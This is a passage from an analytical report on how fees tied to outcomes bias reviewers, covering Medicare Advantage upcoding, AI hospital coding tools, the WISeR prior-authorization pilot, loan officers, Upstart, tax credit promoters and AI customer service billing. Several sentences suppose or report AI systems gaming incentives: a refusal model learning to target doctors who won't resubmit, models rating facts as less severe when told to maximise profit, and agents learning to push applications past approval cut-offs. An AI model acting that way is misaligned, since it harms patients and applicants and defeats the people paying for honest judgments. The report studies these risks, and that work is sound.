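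Software chose some of the conditions on these forms, but Gaffney chose others as a matter of policy. She wrote that DxID put kidney failure on the form of every patient who didn't already have it on record, because it was "worth a ton of money" and most people over 70 had it to some degree. The software's choices could be worse. Cognisight, the firm where Gaffney had earlier done the same work, asked a gynecologist to confirm that her patient had had prostate cancer, because its system had assigned one spouse's disease to both. A doctor would be unlikely to miss that mistake, but could much more easily accept a diagnosis of mild kidney disease in a 75-year-old.

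The form also made agreement easy. Its heading stated that the conditions had existed at the time of the visit and had affected the patient's care, so a doctor who disagreed had to contradict it. Gaffney estimated that doctors spent two or three minutes on each form, and an Independent Health manager reported that they typically worked from memory without opening the records. The form resembles the pre-filled citations in San Diego's red-light camera program.

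CMS guidance said that doctors typically make such corrections within 30 to 60 days. Independent Health submitted diagnoses from about 126,000 of these forms, and more than 72,000 of them came over 240 days after the visit. Gaffney estimated that each form sent was worth about $1,000 to the insurer. At a 20 percent share, DxID would have earned about $200 from a form for which it paid the doctor $25.

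In response to the critics, Gaffney argued that Medicare had set no formal deadline for corrections, that it required insurers to report every condition that affected payment, and that Group Health was applying stricter rules than Medicare did. Her point about deadlines has some merit, since the guidance describes what is typical rather than what is forbidden. But her arguments don't explain why DxID listed kidney failure for patients whose records showed no sign of it.

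A clawback that takes back only the fee is weak, as an episode from 2013 illustrates. After CMS reminded insurers to return overpayments, Cognisight found that 240 of the 845 kidney disease diagnoses it had submitted for Independent Health in 2010 were based on laboratory results alone. Independent Health repaid about $681,000, and Cognisight returned its 20 percent fee, about $136,000. According to the Justice Department, DxID went on adding kidney disease from laboratory results until at least 2017.

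### Settlements instead of verdicts

The case was the first in which the federal government sued a data-mining company for helping a Medicare Advantage plan overcharge, according to KFF Health News' *Justice Department Targets Data Mining in Medicare Advantage Fraud Case*. It was settled on December 20, 2024, according to HHS-OIG's *Medicare Advantage Provider Independent Health to Pay Up To $98M* (2024). Independent Health agreed to pay $34.5 million on behalf of itself and DxID, which had closed in 2021, and up to $63.5 million more under certain conditions. Gaffney agreed to pay $2 million.

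The settlement did not determine liability. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Independent Health to Pay Up To $98M* states that the claims "are allegations only", and KFF Health News' *In Settling Fraud Case, New York Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay* reports that neither Independent Health nor Gaffney admitted wrongdoing. The Justice Department based the amount on what Independent Health could afford, so it doesn't measure the alleged overcharging. The insurer must also let an outside organization review a sample of its patients' records every year for five years.

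Group Health had settled in November 2020 for $6.3 million, also denying wrongdoing. DxID's reviews had brought it nearly $33 million. If a third of that was improper, Group Health kept about $8.7 million of improper money after DxID's fee, more than it paid to settle. The proportion is unknown, but a penalty of this size would deter an insurer only if fairly little of the money were improper.

In January 2026, the Justice Department announced that affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which had taken over Group Health in 2017, would pay $556 million over separate allegations. It said that Kaiser had pressed doctors to add diagnoses long after visits and had linked doctors' and facilities' bonuses to targets for added diagnoses. Like an outside vendor's percentage fee, these bonuses depended on whether diagnoses were added. That August, Monogram Health, a home care company, agreed to pay $2.4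 million over unsupported diagnosis codes under its contracts with the insurers Cigna and Humana (Mukherjee, 2026, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*).

### An alert paid for by a drug maker

A company can also pay to influence medical software without paying for individual answers. Practice Fusion sold doctors' offices electronic records software that showed alerts about patients' care. In 2016, Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert, which prompted doctors to ask how much pain a patient was in and then listed treatments that included long-acting opioids, the kind Purdue sold.

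The alert ran until 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. According to the court papers, doctors who received it prescribed long-acting opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. The alert may not have caused the difference, since the two groups of doctors may have had different patients.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, of which about $26 million was criminal fines and forfeiture. The rest settled civil claims, some of which concerned sponsorship by other drug companies and false statements about what the software could do. Unlike Independent Health, Practice Fusion admitted the facts of the opioid scheme. Later that year, Purdue pleaded guilty to charges that covered its payments to Practice Fusion.

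Purdue paid for the design of the alert rather than for each prescription, so an auditor who looked only for a fee for each yes would have found nothing wrong with the contract. But Purdue still earned more with each prescription, and it helped shape the rules that led to them.

### AI tools that write and code medical notes

Hospitals have a similar incentive with ordinary private insurance. An insurer usually pays a fixed price for a hospital stay, depending on the main illness and whether the patient had complications. One extra diagnosis can move the stay into a higher-priced category. A hospital that uses AI to find such diagnoses is the system's operator, and it is paid more when the system finds a complication.

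Ambient scribes and coding software both affect these diagnoses. Ambient scribes listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note. Coding software reads notes, laboratory results and problem lists and suggests diagnoses to bill. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit hospital respondents, in which 60 percent were testing or using ambient scribes and 45 percent were testing or using software that codes on its own.

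Vendors advertise that their software raises revenue. Wennberg and colleagues quote one that promises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, and another that promises $5 back for every $1 spent. Neither claim shows that the vendor takes a percentage of that revenue, as DxID did, and there seems to be little public information about how these contracts set the price. A vendor paid a flat fee would have a weaker form of the same incentive, because hospitals that buy the software to raise revenue will choose the product that finds the most diagnoses.

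The main estimates of the cost come from insurers, who would benefit from lower bills. Wennberg and colleagues work with Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers. They analyzed hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of stays with complications rose from about 47 to 60 percent in the tenth of hospitals where coding changed the most, and by 4 percentage points in the other hospitals.

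To estimate the effect, they calculated what the later stays would have cost with the earlier mix of simple and complicated cases. They attributed the difference between that and the actual cost to coding. It accounted for about a fifth of a 9 percent rise in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024. BCBSA put the national figure at roughly $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

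A second BCBSA study covered 2024 and 2025. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that billing at higher severity levels cost the association's insurers $942 million more over those two years than it would have at 2023 levels, or about $9 for each of their 100 million members. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of the increase. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial blockage rose by 55 percent and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent.

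These figures have three weaknesses as evidence about AI. The method counts any real increase in illness as a coding effect. Wennberg and colleagues also didn't measure which hospitals used the tools. They inferred the connection from the timing, although they cite research showing that hospitals were already coding patients as sicker between 2012 and 2019, when people did most of the coding. Finally, sorting hospitals by growth guarantees that the top group will show the most growth, whatever the cause.

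BCBSA's own staff make more cautious claims than the headlines. Luke Chalker, who runs its data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute" (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, said that some of the change might be correct coding but that she thought inflated coding was more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

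### Better records or inflated ones?

Vendors reply that the tools correct years of incomplete records, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The American Hospital Association adds in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients are getting older and that hospitals have a legal duty to code correctly. Aging is a poor explanation for a sudden change at a few hospitals, but the argument about missing records is harder to dismiss.

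Anemia after childbirth is the insurers' best example. Wennberg and colleagues looked at hospitals where this diagnosis had grown by at least 30 percent. Its share of maternity stays there rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent in three years. The same numbers fit two opposite explanations, shown here for 1,000 maternity stays:

| Explanation | Coded before | Coded after | Truly anemic | Missed before | Wrong after |
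|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old records were incomplete | 40 | 123 | 123 | 83 | 0 |
| The old records were accurate | 40 | 123 | 40 | 0 | 83 |

The hospital's bills are identical in both rows. If the old records were incomplete, the hospital used to be paid too little, and if they were accurate, it is now paid too much. More data on how many diagnoses hospitals billed would not show which is true.

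The rate at the other hospitals barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.2 percent. The fast-growing hospitals started at about half that rate, and the first half of their increase only brought them level, so that part looks like catching up. The second half took them well above the others, which is harder to explain by missing records unless the other hospitals were still missing many cases.

The insurers' main argument is that treatment didn't increase as much as diagnoses. In the fast-growing hospitals, the share of maternity patients who received a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. If the extra patients diagnosed had been severely anemic, transfusions should have risen much more. But doctors usually treat mild anemia with iron, and the previously overlooked cases were probably mild. The transfusion figures are good evidence that the patients weren't much sicker, but weaker evidence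 that the diagnoses were false.

RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* makes the related objection that the insurers misunderstand the rules for reporting a secondary diagnosis. Those rules also cover conditions that staff tested for or monitored, so a hospital can properly report a condition it didn't treat. But a rule that allows a code after one blood test is well suited to software, which can check every test result in the hospital.

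Chart reviews provide the most informative evidence. One Blue Cross insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with an anemia diagnosis had jumped from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, then of the 235 diagnoses per 1,000 stays, fewer than 47 were valid and more than 188 were not. The vendors could still be partly right. The hospitals had coded only 29 cases per 1,000 stays two years earlier, so they might have found up to 18 real cases per 1,000 that they used to miss.

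The insurer chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country for this audit, its own obstetrician took part in the review, and Wennberg and colleagues don't report how many charts it covered. The audit is strong evidence of a problem at that system, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

An independent study could settle more of the dispute by comparing similar hospitals before and after they adopted a particular tool, and by having outside doctors judge a sample of charts, ideally in a blind review. The sample would need to include patients without the diagnosis, since an audit of billed cases can find false diagnoses but not missed ones. No published study seems to have done all of this for the current tools.

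Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the diagnoses AI finds are legitimate but that some "don't influence the patient's care". A chart review would count these diagnoses as correct, and the insurer would pay more for the same treatment because the price assumes that a patient with the condition costs more to treat. Fixing this would mean changing the prices rather than the software.

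## What has happened where a refusal earns the fee?

Prior authorization means a doctor must ask the payer to approve a treatment before giving it. Private insurers use it widely, but original Medicare, the part the government runs itself, long required it for only a few services. In January 2026, CMS extended it to more than a dozen kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs until the end of 2031. In each state, a technology company reviews the requests and earns a fee for refusals but not for approvals.

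The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS chose non-emergency services that already have published coverage rules. It had reason to look for waste because Original Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022.

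A doctor can also skip the request, treat the patient and submit a claim. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and earns a fee if it denies the claim.

The six companies are Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter, according to *FOIA Request* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot. Under CMS's rules, software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician must review every refusal. The software can therefore decide which requests pass at once and which go to a person. The public knows little about the companies' AI. EFF asked for any tests of its accuracy or bias. In September 2026, after receiving about 1,000 pages, EFF wrote that important questions about the AI systems remained open.

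### How much a refusal is worth

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the payment formula for a refused request:

fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is what Medicare typically spent on the treatment in that area over the previous 12 months. It includes most other services billed for the same day but excludes the patient's share. The discount accounts for money Medicare would have saved without the pilot, and equals the percentage of claims for the treatment that Medicare's regional contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier depends on a score for measures such as accuracy and speed.

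The example below assumes a benchmark of $1,000 and uses a 3 percent discount, a figure that CMS chose as an illustration.

| Company's quality score | Benchmark after discount | 25% share | Quality multiplier | Fee per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 100% | $970 | $242.50 | 100% | $242.50 |
| 60 to 84% | $970 | $242.50 | 95% | $230.38 |
| Below 60% | $970 | $242.50 | 90% | $218.25 |

The fee rises with the price of the treatment. If an implant had a benchmark of $20,000, refusing it would earn $4,850 at the same discount, though reviewing the request might take no longer.

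The current share is 25 percent, but some reports have given a lower figure. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*, citing EFF, put it at up to 20 percent. The payment section of the request for applications specifies only "a percentage" of the savings. The lower figure may have been correct before CMS amended the payment method in December 2025.

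If a company refuses the same doctor's request for the same patient and treatment more than once within 120 days, it can earn only one fee. If the doctor resubmits the request in that time and the company approves it, the company earns nothing. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes this as one payment per patient, but under the guide, a request that arrives after the 120 days counts as new, so a second refusal can earn a second fee. If the company approves the later request instead, it apparently keeps the fee for the first refusal, even if the patient qualified for the treatment all along.

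The guide also lets companies refuse a request for technical errors or insufficient documents. Its payment conditions don't exclude such refusals, although a shorter CMS summary says the fee is for requests that fail Medicare's coverage criteria. If the guide's wording applies, a company could earn $242.50 when a doctor leaves out a document and never sends it later.

### Do the safeguards outweigh the fee?

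CMS says the payment method discourages wrong refusals. Its main safeguards are clinician review, unlimited resubmissions, the loss of the fee after a successful appeal, and audits.

Clinician review makes a refusal more expensive than an approval, which software can issue at almost no cost. If a review costs $50 (an assumed figure), the company still gains $192.50 from a refusal, down from $242.50, and earns nothing from an approval. The clinician may correct the software's mistakes, but works for the company that earns the fee and may see the software's recommendation first. EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions.

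Unlimited resubmission is probably a stronger check. A doctor can send the request again and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has the relevant expertise, and the company has to pay for each new review. If the company refuses a valid request and the doctor gives up, the company gains $192.50. If the doctor resubmits and wins, the company earns no fee and has paid for two reviews, so it loses $100. Wrong refusals are therefore profitable on average unless doctors get about 66 percent of them reversed. For the $20,000 implant, the figure is 98 percent.

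In principle, a company could increase its income by refusing the doctors who are least likely to resubmit. A model trained to predict which refusals end in a fee could learn to target these doctors without anyone intending it, because its training would count a refusal as a success when the doctor gave up. There is no evidence that any of the six companies has trained a model this way.

Appeals can catch even fewer wrong refusals, because nobody can appeal the refusal itself. The doctor or patient can appeal only after the doctor has provided the treatment and billed Medicare, and Medicare has denied the claim. Before the treatment, the doctor must give the patient written notice that Medicare is not expected to pay. A patient who can't risk the bill may decline the treatment, and then there is no claim to appeal.

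CMS takes back the fee if an appeal succeeds, but the earlier formula showed that a wrong refusal is still at least as profitable as an approval if the fee is all the operator can lose. No appeal rate for WISeR seems to be public. In the early recovery audits, hospitals and other providers appealed only 11.3 percent of the overpayment findings, even though they had already treated the patients and been paid. Doctors will probably appeal less often if they must first give a treatment without knowing whether anyone will pay for it.

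Audits don't depend on anyone complaining, so they could catch wrong refusals that patients and doctors accept. But the automatic penalty is small, and accuracy is only one part of the quality score that determines it. A company that refuses 1,000 requests at $242.50 each earns $242,500. The lowest score would cost it $24,250, which it could recover by refusing about 111 more requests.

CMS can go further by withholding payments or removing a company from the pilot. A company that expects to earn fees until 2031 has much more to lose from removal than from a 10 percent cut. How well these penalties deter wrong refusals depends on how many cases CMS audits and how many errors it tolerates. CMS says it may remove a company with "a high rate of inaccuracy", but its published guidance doesn't define a high rate.

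A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and has 90 percent of them approved is exempt from the reviews for at least a year. But the company that earns its fee from refusals also decides which requests to approve, and refusing two out of ten is enough to keep a doctor in the program.

### Reviewers who earn the same either way

Medicare already had reviewers without this conflict. Its regional contractors process claims, check some of them before payment, and handle prior authorization for the services that needed it before WISeR. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, reports in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS pays them for the pre-payment checks based on what the checks cost. A contractor that spends $50 on a review recovers that money whether it approves or denies the claim.

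Reimbursing a contractor for its costs, though, gives it little reason to work faster or look harder for waste. CMS argues that under the new method, taxpayers owe the companies nothing unless spending falls, and the companies bear the cost of the reviews. It also says the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers. These are advantages for the payer, but under the formula a wrongly refused treatment counts as a saving unless someone gets the refusal reversed.

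Some of CMS's evidence for prior authorization comes from programs without such a fee. In its request for applications, CMS reports that prior authorization helped cut Medicare's half-yearly spending on a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatments, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. CMS also cites an evaluation of prior authorization for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips, which found no increase in deaths or hospital stays. This evidence supports checking requests in advance, but it doesn't show that the reviewer needs a share of the savings.

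Medicare's recovery auditors are the closest precedent for WISeR's fee, since they also earn a percentage of what they save the program. But they review claims after treatment, so a wrong finding costs the hospital money, whereas a wrong WISeR refusal can prevent a patient from being treated. Appeals seem to have missed many of the auditors' errors in the original pilot, and CMS later tightened the rules for taking back their fees and set accuracy requirements.

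WISeR has a similar clawback, and CMS normally settles the fees at least 120 days after a quarter ends. But CMS may pay half of the projected fees before the time for resubmissions has run out and correct the amount later.

### What the first year has shown

According to the records that EFF obtained, two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, which reviews requests in Washington state, refused more than it approved. At the assumed fee of $242.50, 20,000 refusals would be worth $4.85 million if none were reversed.

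Virtix's rate is high even by the standards of private insurers, which also save money by refusing. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across three insurance markets. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports a range of 2 to 25 percent among insurers.

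The comparison doesn't prove that Virtix set its threshold for approval too high. CMS chose the WISeR treatments because it suspected waste, so a fair reviewer might refuse an unusually large share of them. Doctors were also new to the process and may have left out documents. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to re-review a random sample of the refusals without knowing the original decisions.

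CMS had its own doubts about Virtix. Between January and March 2026 it wrote to four of the six companies, and it released the letters in October because of EFF's lawsuit. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes what they contained:

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the required three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
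| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a late start and technical faults, and said its medical reviews were unaffected |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline of February 5 | None in the released records |

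CMS also demanded a correction plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments if it missed the deadlines.

Most of these complaints are about delay and poor administration, which a rushed launch could explain without any influence from the fee. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer even told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready, which would have earned it no fees for refusals. Only the complaint about Virtix's denial patterns is directly about which answers a company gave. The letters do not show that the fee caused any refusal, that any particular refusal was wrong, or that a patient lost treatment they needed.

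Doctors and hospitals report harm from the delays. In the feedback on Innovaccer that EFF published, some doctors described patients in severe pain waiting for approval of spinal procedures. In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. The survey was small, and the hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment. However, decision letters and appointment records could confirm or disprove the waiting times they reported.

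The best evidence on treatment comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in *JAMA*. They compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country, before and after the pilot began. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that steroid injections for back pain were 15 percent below the expected level in the first six months, and the other targeted treatments were nearly 20 percent below it. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

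Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that use of untargeted services didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. He also points out that the records weren't limited to Medicare patients, so the effect on the patients in the pilot may have been larger. If half the injections normally went to those patients and nobody else's care changed, a 15 percent drop overall would mean a 30 percent drop among them.

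The study doesn't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, as Neprash says. It also can't separate the effect of the fee from that of prior authorization, because both began at the same time and all six companies are paid by the same formula. Part of the drop may also come from doctors who stopped making requests, and the companies earn nothing from requests that are never made. Testing the effect of the fee would require paying some companies for their costs and others a share of the savings, ideally with companies assigned at random, and then comparing their refusals of similar requests.

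In its May decision, GAO found that the notice setting up WISeR was a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO did not decide whether the companies had refused too much, but according to Hanson, it concluded that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

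In June 2026, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal funding for the WISeR pilot, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. Congress then passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027.

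CMS has considered expanding the pilot. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. Wrongly refusing cancer treatment could do far more harm than wrongly refusing a back injection, but the payment formula depends on the price of a treatment and not on the harm of going without it.

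## What has happened in lending, tax credits and customer service?

In lending, unlike in the WISeR pilot, researchers have been able to compare loan officers on different kinds of pay. They used later repayment records to check how good the officers' judgments were.

### Loan officers paid by volume

One large bank compared two ways of paying its small-business loan officers by moving some of them from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) found that these officers made 31 percent more loans, and that their loans were 15 percent larger and had a 24 percent higher default rate.

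Together, these changes increase the amount of money in default more than any one of them would alone. Suppose the officers used to make 100 loans of $100,000 each, and five defaulted. They now make 131 loans of $115,000 each, and about eight default. Total lending has grown by 51 percent, but the money in default has grown by 87 percent, from $500,000 to about $934,000.

The new borrowers looked no worse on paper. Loan officers normally also use soft information, such as an impression of the owner that doesn't fit on a form. When they were paid by volume, they gave more weight to the hard information in the file. The bank's statistical model of defaults then lost its predictive power, probably because the same figures no longer meant that an officer had also examined the borrower closely. An AI model trained on loans that careful people approved could fail in the same way when those people's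 pay changes, even if the model itself doesn't change.

It is less clear how much the officers lowered their standards. Officers paid by volume also looked for new customers, who may have been riskier from the start, and the published paper emphasizes this explanation. An earlier version, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), put the rise in defaults at 28 percent and attributed it to lax approval and aggressive loan terms. It also found that bad loans were more common among those made at the end of the month. That pattern is easier to explain by officers hurrying to raise their monthly totals than by riskier applicants alone.

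An experiment with bank loan officers in India avoided the problem of new applicants by using past loan applications. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) had the officers judge these applications under different pay schemes. When officers gained from good loans and lost from bad ones, they examined the files more carefully and made more profitable decisions. When they were paid for approvals, they rated the same loans as significantly less risky, by up to 0.3 standard deviations in an early version of the study. Paying for approvals therefore changed their estimate of the risk as well as their willingness to accept it. Similarly, in an experiment by So, language models rated the same facts as less severe when told to maximize profit.

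Hiring more cautious loan officers might not help much. Cole and colleagues found that risk-averse, optimistic and overconfident officers all responded to incentive pay in about the same way. Paying for loan quality also worked less well when the payment came later. This is a problem for any bonus or clawback that depends on repayment, since a consumer loan can take years to go bad. The decisions in the study put no bank's money at risk, so the effects in a real branch could be larger or smaller.

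### When the software makes the decision

Letting a scoring model decide on loans does not necessarily stop loan officers from influencing the decision. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications that software rated using only hard information. The loan officers earned more by lending more, and they significantly manipulated the ratings.

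These officers entered an application, looked at the score, changed the data and entered it again. They had to change the data because a conventional scoring model gives the same answer to the same data. In the language model case described earlier, repeated scoring was enough to raise the approval rate because the model's answers varied by chance.

In a 2013 working paper, Berg and colleagues found that officers used the extra attempts to move loans over the cut-off, and that they also did this when the bank changed the cut-off. Some of the changes could have been honest corrections of typing errors, but such errors should be about as common just above the cut-off as just below it. Loans that had needed more attempts were also more likely to default, which is the opposite of what honest corrections should produce.

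All three studies measured people. The study by Berg and colleagues comes closest to testing an AI system because a model produced the rating, but the model itself wasn't biased toward approval. An AI agent that collects an applicant's documents and fills in the form could learn the same trick if its training rewarded approvals. No study seems to have tested this.

### AI lenders that pass on the risk

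In the second quarter of 2026, Upstart earned $348 million of its $365 million in revenue from fees. The other $17 million came from the loans and related assets it held, after interest costs and $28 million of reductions, mostly for changes in their estimated value. Upstart therefore depends far more on making loans than on holding them.

The bank that formally makes a loan may hold it only briefly. According to Upstart's *Commitments and Contingencies*, some lending partners keep their loans for three days or longer, after which Upstart must buy them. At the end of 2025, Upstart had promised to buy $116.9 million of these loans. Loans pass through this stage quickly, and that sum equals a little over three days of all lending on the platform, which came to roughly $3.2 billion in the previous three months.

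A bank that keeps a loan for three days has only a little reason to check whether the default estimate is too low: Upstart pays its partners a monthly fee on the loans they don't keep, and the fee depends on the borrowers' payments. Upstart also has its own money at risk. Besides the loans on its balance sheet, it has "beneficial interest" assets from deals in which it shares the risk with investors. It held $546 million of these in June 2026, up from $396 million six months earlier.

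Upstart's loans look better on one of its two published performance measures than on the other. Upstart reported in its 2025 shareholder letter that the loans from each of eight recent quarters had returned at least 6.23 percentage points more than US government bonds, with an average of 7.09 points. But in its August 2026 filing, it forecast that personal loans from five quarters (April 2023 to March 2024, and the last three months of 2024) would miss the returns it targeted when it made them. Three of those five quarters are among the eight in the letter.

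A group of loans can beat government bonds and still miss its target. Suppose government bonds pay 4 percent, the target for the loans is 12 percent, and the loans return 10.5 percent. Investors have earned 6.5 points more than government bonds pay, but 1.5 points less than they were told to expect. The comparison with the target is more useful for judging the model, because government bonds carry almost no risk of default and any consumer loan should offer a much higher return.

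The missed targets don't prove that the fee influenced the model. Four of the five quarters were consecutive, so the model may have been slow to adjust to a change in the economy. Looser standards also can't explain most of Upstart's recent growth. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Upstart reported 86 percent more loans than a year earlier, while the share of inquiries that ended in a loan rose only from 18.0 to 19.4 percent, so inquiries must have grown by about 73 percent.

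At the end of 2025, Upstart released Model 25, a new version of its model whose training data included past applicants who had taken similar loans elsewhere. This partly addresses the selective labels problem, since Upstart can now learn how some of the people it turned away repaid other lenders. Upstart reports that accuracy improved more than 100 times as much for loans it hadn't previously won as for loans it had, but this ratio is hard to interpret without the size of the second gain. The data still leaves out people whom every lender refused.

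Upstart's lending kept growing in 2026, and the company is preparing to open its own bank (PYMNTS, *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch*, 2026). The bank would reduce the conflict only if it kept a large share of its loans. Unlike the loan-officer studies, the evidence on Upstart concerns a model, but it has no comparison group. Nobody has published a test of the same kind of model at a firm that earns a flat fee.

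### Tax credits claimed for a share of the refund

Some firms help businesses claim tax credits and take a percentage of what the tax authority pays out. The US employee retention credit, for employers who kept paying staff during the pandemic, was worth up to $26,000 per employee and attracted many such firms. A firm that charges 20 percent earns $40,000 on a $200,000 refund. The employer signs the claim and must repay the money if the claim proves invalid.

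In September 2023, the IRS stopped processing new claims because it feared that many were improper. In June 2024, it reported on a review of more than a million claims worth about $86 billion. Between 10 and 20 percent showed clear signs of being wrong, another 60 to 70 percent carried an unacceptable risk of error, and 10 to 20 percent looked low-risk. These were risk categories rather than audit results, so the true error rate could be well below the first two groups' combined 70 to 90 percent. By July 2024, the IRS had also opened 460 criminal cases over claims worth nearly $7 billion.

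In the first round of its voluntary disclosure program, the IRS let employers who came forward repay only 80 percent of the credit. It explained that many promoters had taken a percentage fee, so the employers had never received the full amount. In effect, the public paid part of the promoters' fees on invalid claims. Employers also had to name the firms that had advised them, which gave the IRS a way to pursue the promoters.

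In the UK, companies can claim tax relief for research and development, often through advisers who also charge a percentage. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, estimated that 16.7 percent of the relief, or £1.13 billion, was lost to error and fraud in the 2020–21 tax year. The figure was 24.4 percent for the scheme used by small and medium-sized companies. HMRC's earlier estimates had been below 5 percent. The estimate rose largely because HMRC checked a random sample of claims, which catches errors that no one has a reason to report.

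HMRC then required claimants to name their advisers and, from April 2024, largely stopped paying refunds into advisers' accounts. That made it harder for an adviser to deduct its fee before the client saw the money. HMRC later estimated an error and fraud rate of 7.8 percent for 2023–24. It had introduced other checks around the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the payment rule alone.

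Neither authority's overall rate distinguishes advisers paid a percentage from those who charge by the hour. The rules for both credits were also complicated, and a business could make errors without using an adviser. The figures show that errors were common where percentage fees were common, but not how many errors the fees caused.

Some advisers now use AI to sort engineers' project records into qualifying and non-qualifying work or to draft the technical description. Neither authority seems to have published an error rate for claims prepared this way, so the evidence is mostly about work done by people. The court ruling and the proposed rule on contingent tax fees described earlier don't distinguish between a person and a program.

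### Customer service billed by the resolution

Vendors of AI customer service agents promote fees per result more than their clients use them. In a survey quoted by Mitchell (2026), in *Outcome-Based Pricing Models*, 76 percent of large-company buyers were open to the idea, but only 5 percent had signed such a contract by July 2026. The vendors also disagree about what a resolution is:

| Vendor | What the client pays for | If the customer goes silent | Price |
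|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | The customer confirms the answer or asks for no more help | Resolved after 24 hours | $0.99 |
| Zendesk | The AI agent handles the request and a second model judges it resolved | The second model decides after 72 hours | $1.50 to $2.00 |
| Sierra | Whatever result the contract specifies | Depends on the contract | Negotiated |
| Salesforce Help Agent | The customer says the case was resolved | Apparently not counted | $2.00 |

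Intercom's promotional material has sometimes oversimplified the billing rules for Fin, its AI customer service agent. The introduction to an interview published by Stripe states that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. But Intercom also charges when the customer doesn't reply, and according to Fin's billing page, these "assumed resolutions" include customers who leave frustrated.

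Suppose Fin answers 1,000 customers. Of these, 500 confirm that the answer helped, 200 ask for a person, and 300 leave without replying. Intercom bills the client $792 for 800 resolutions, which include the 300 who left without replying. If 90 of those 300 had given up, the client paid about $89 for failures, and the true resolution rate was 71 percent instead of 80.

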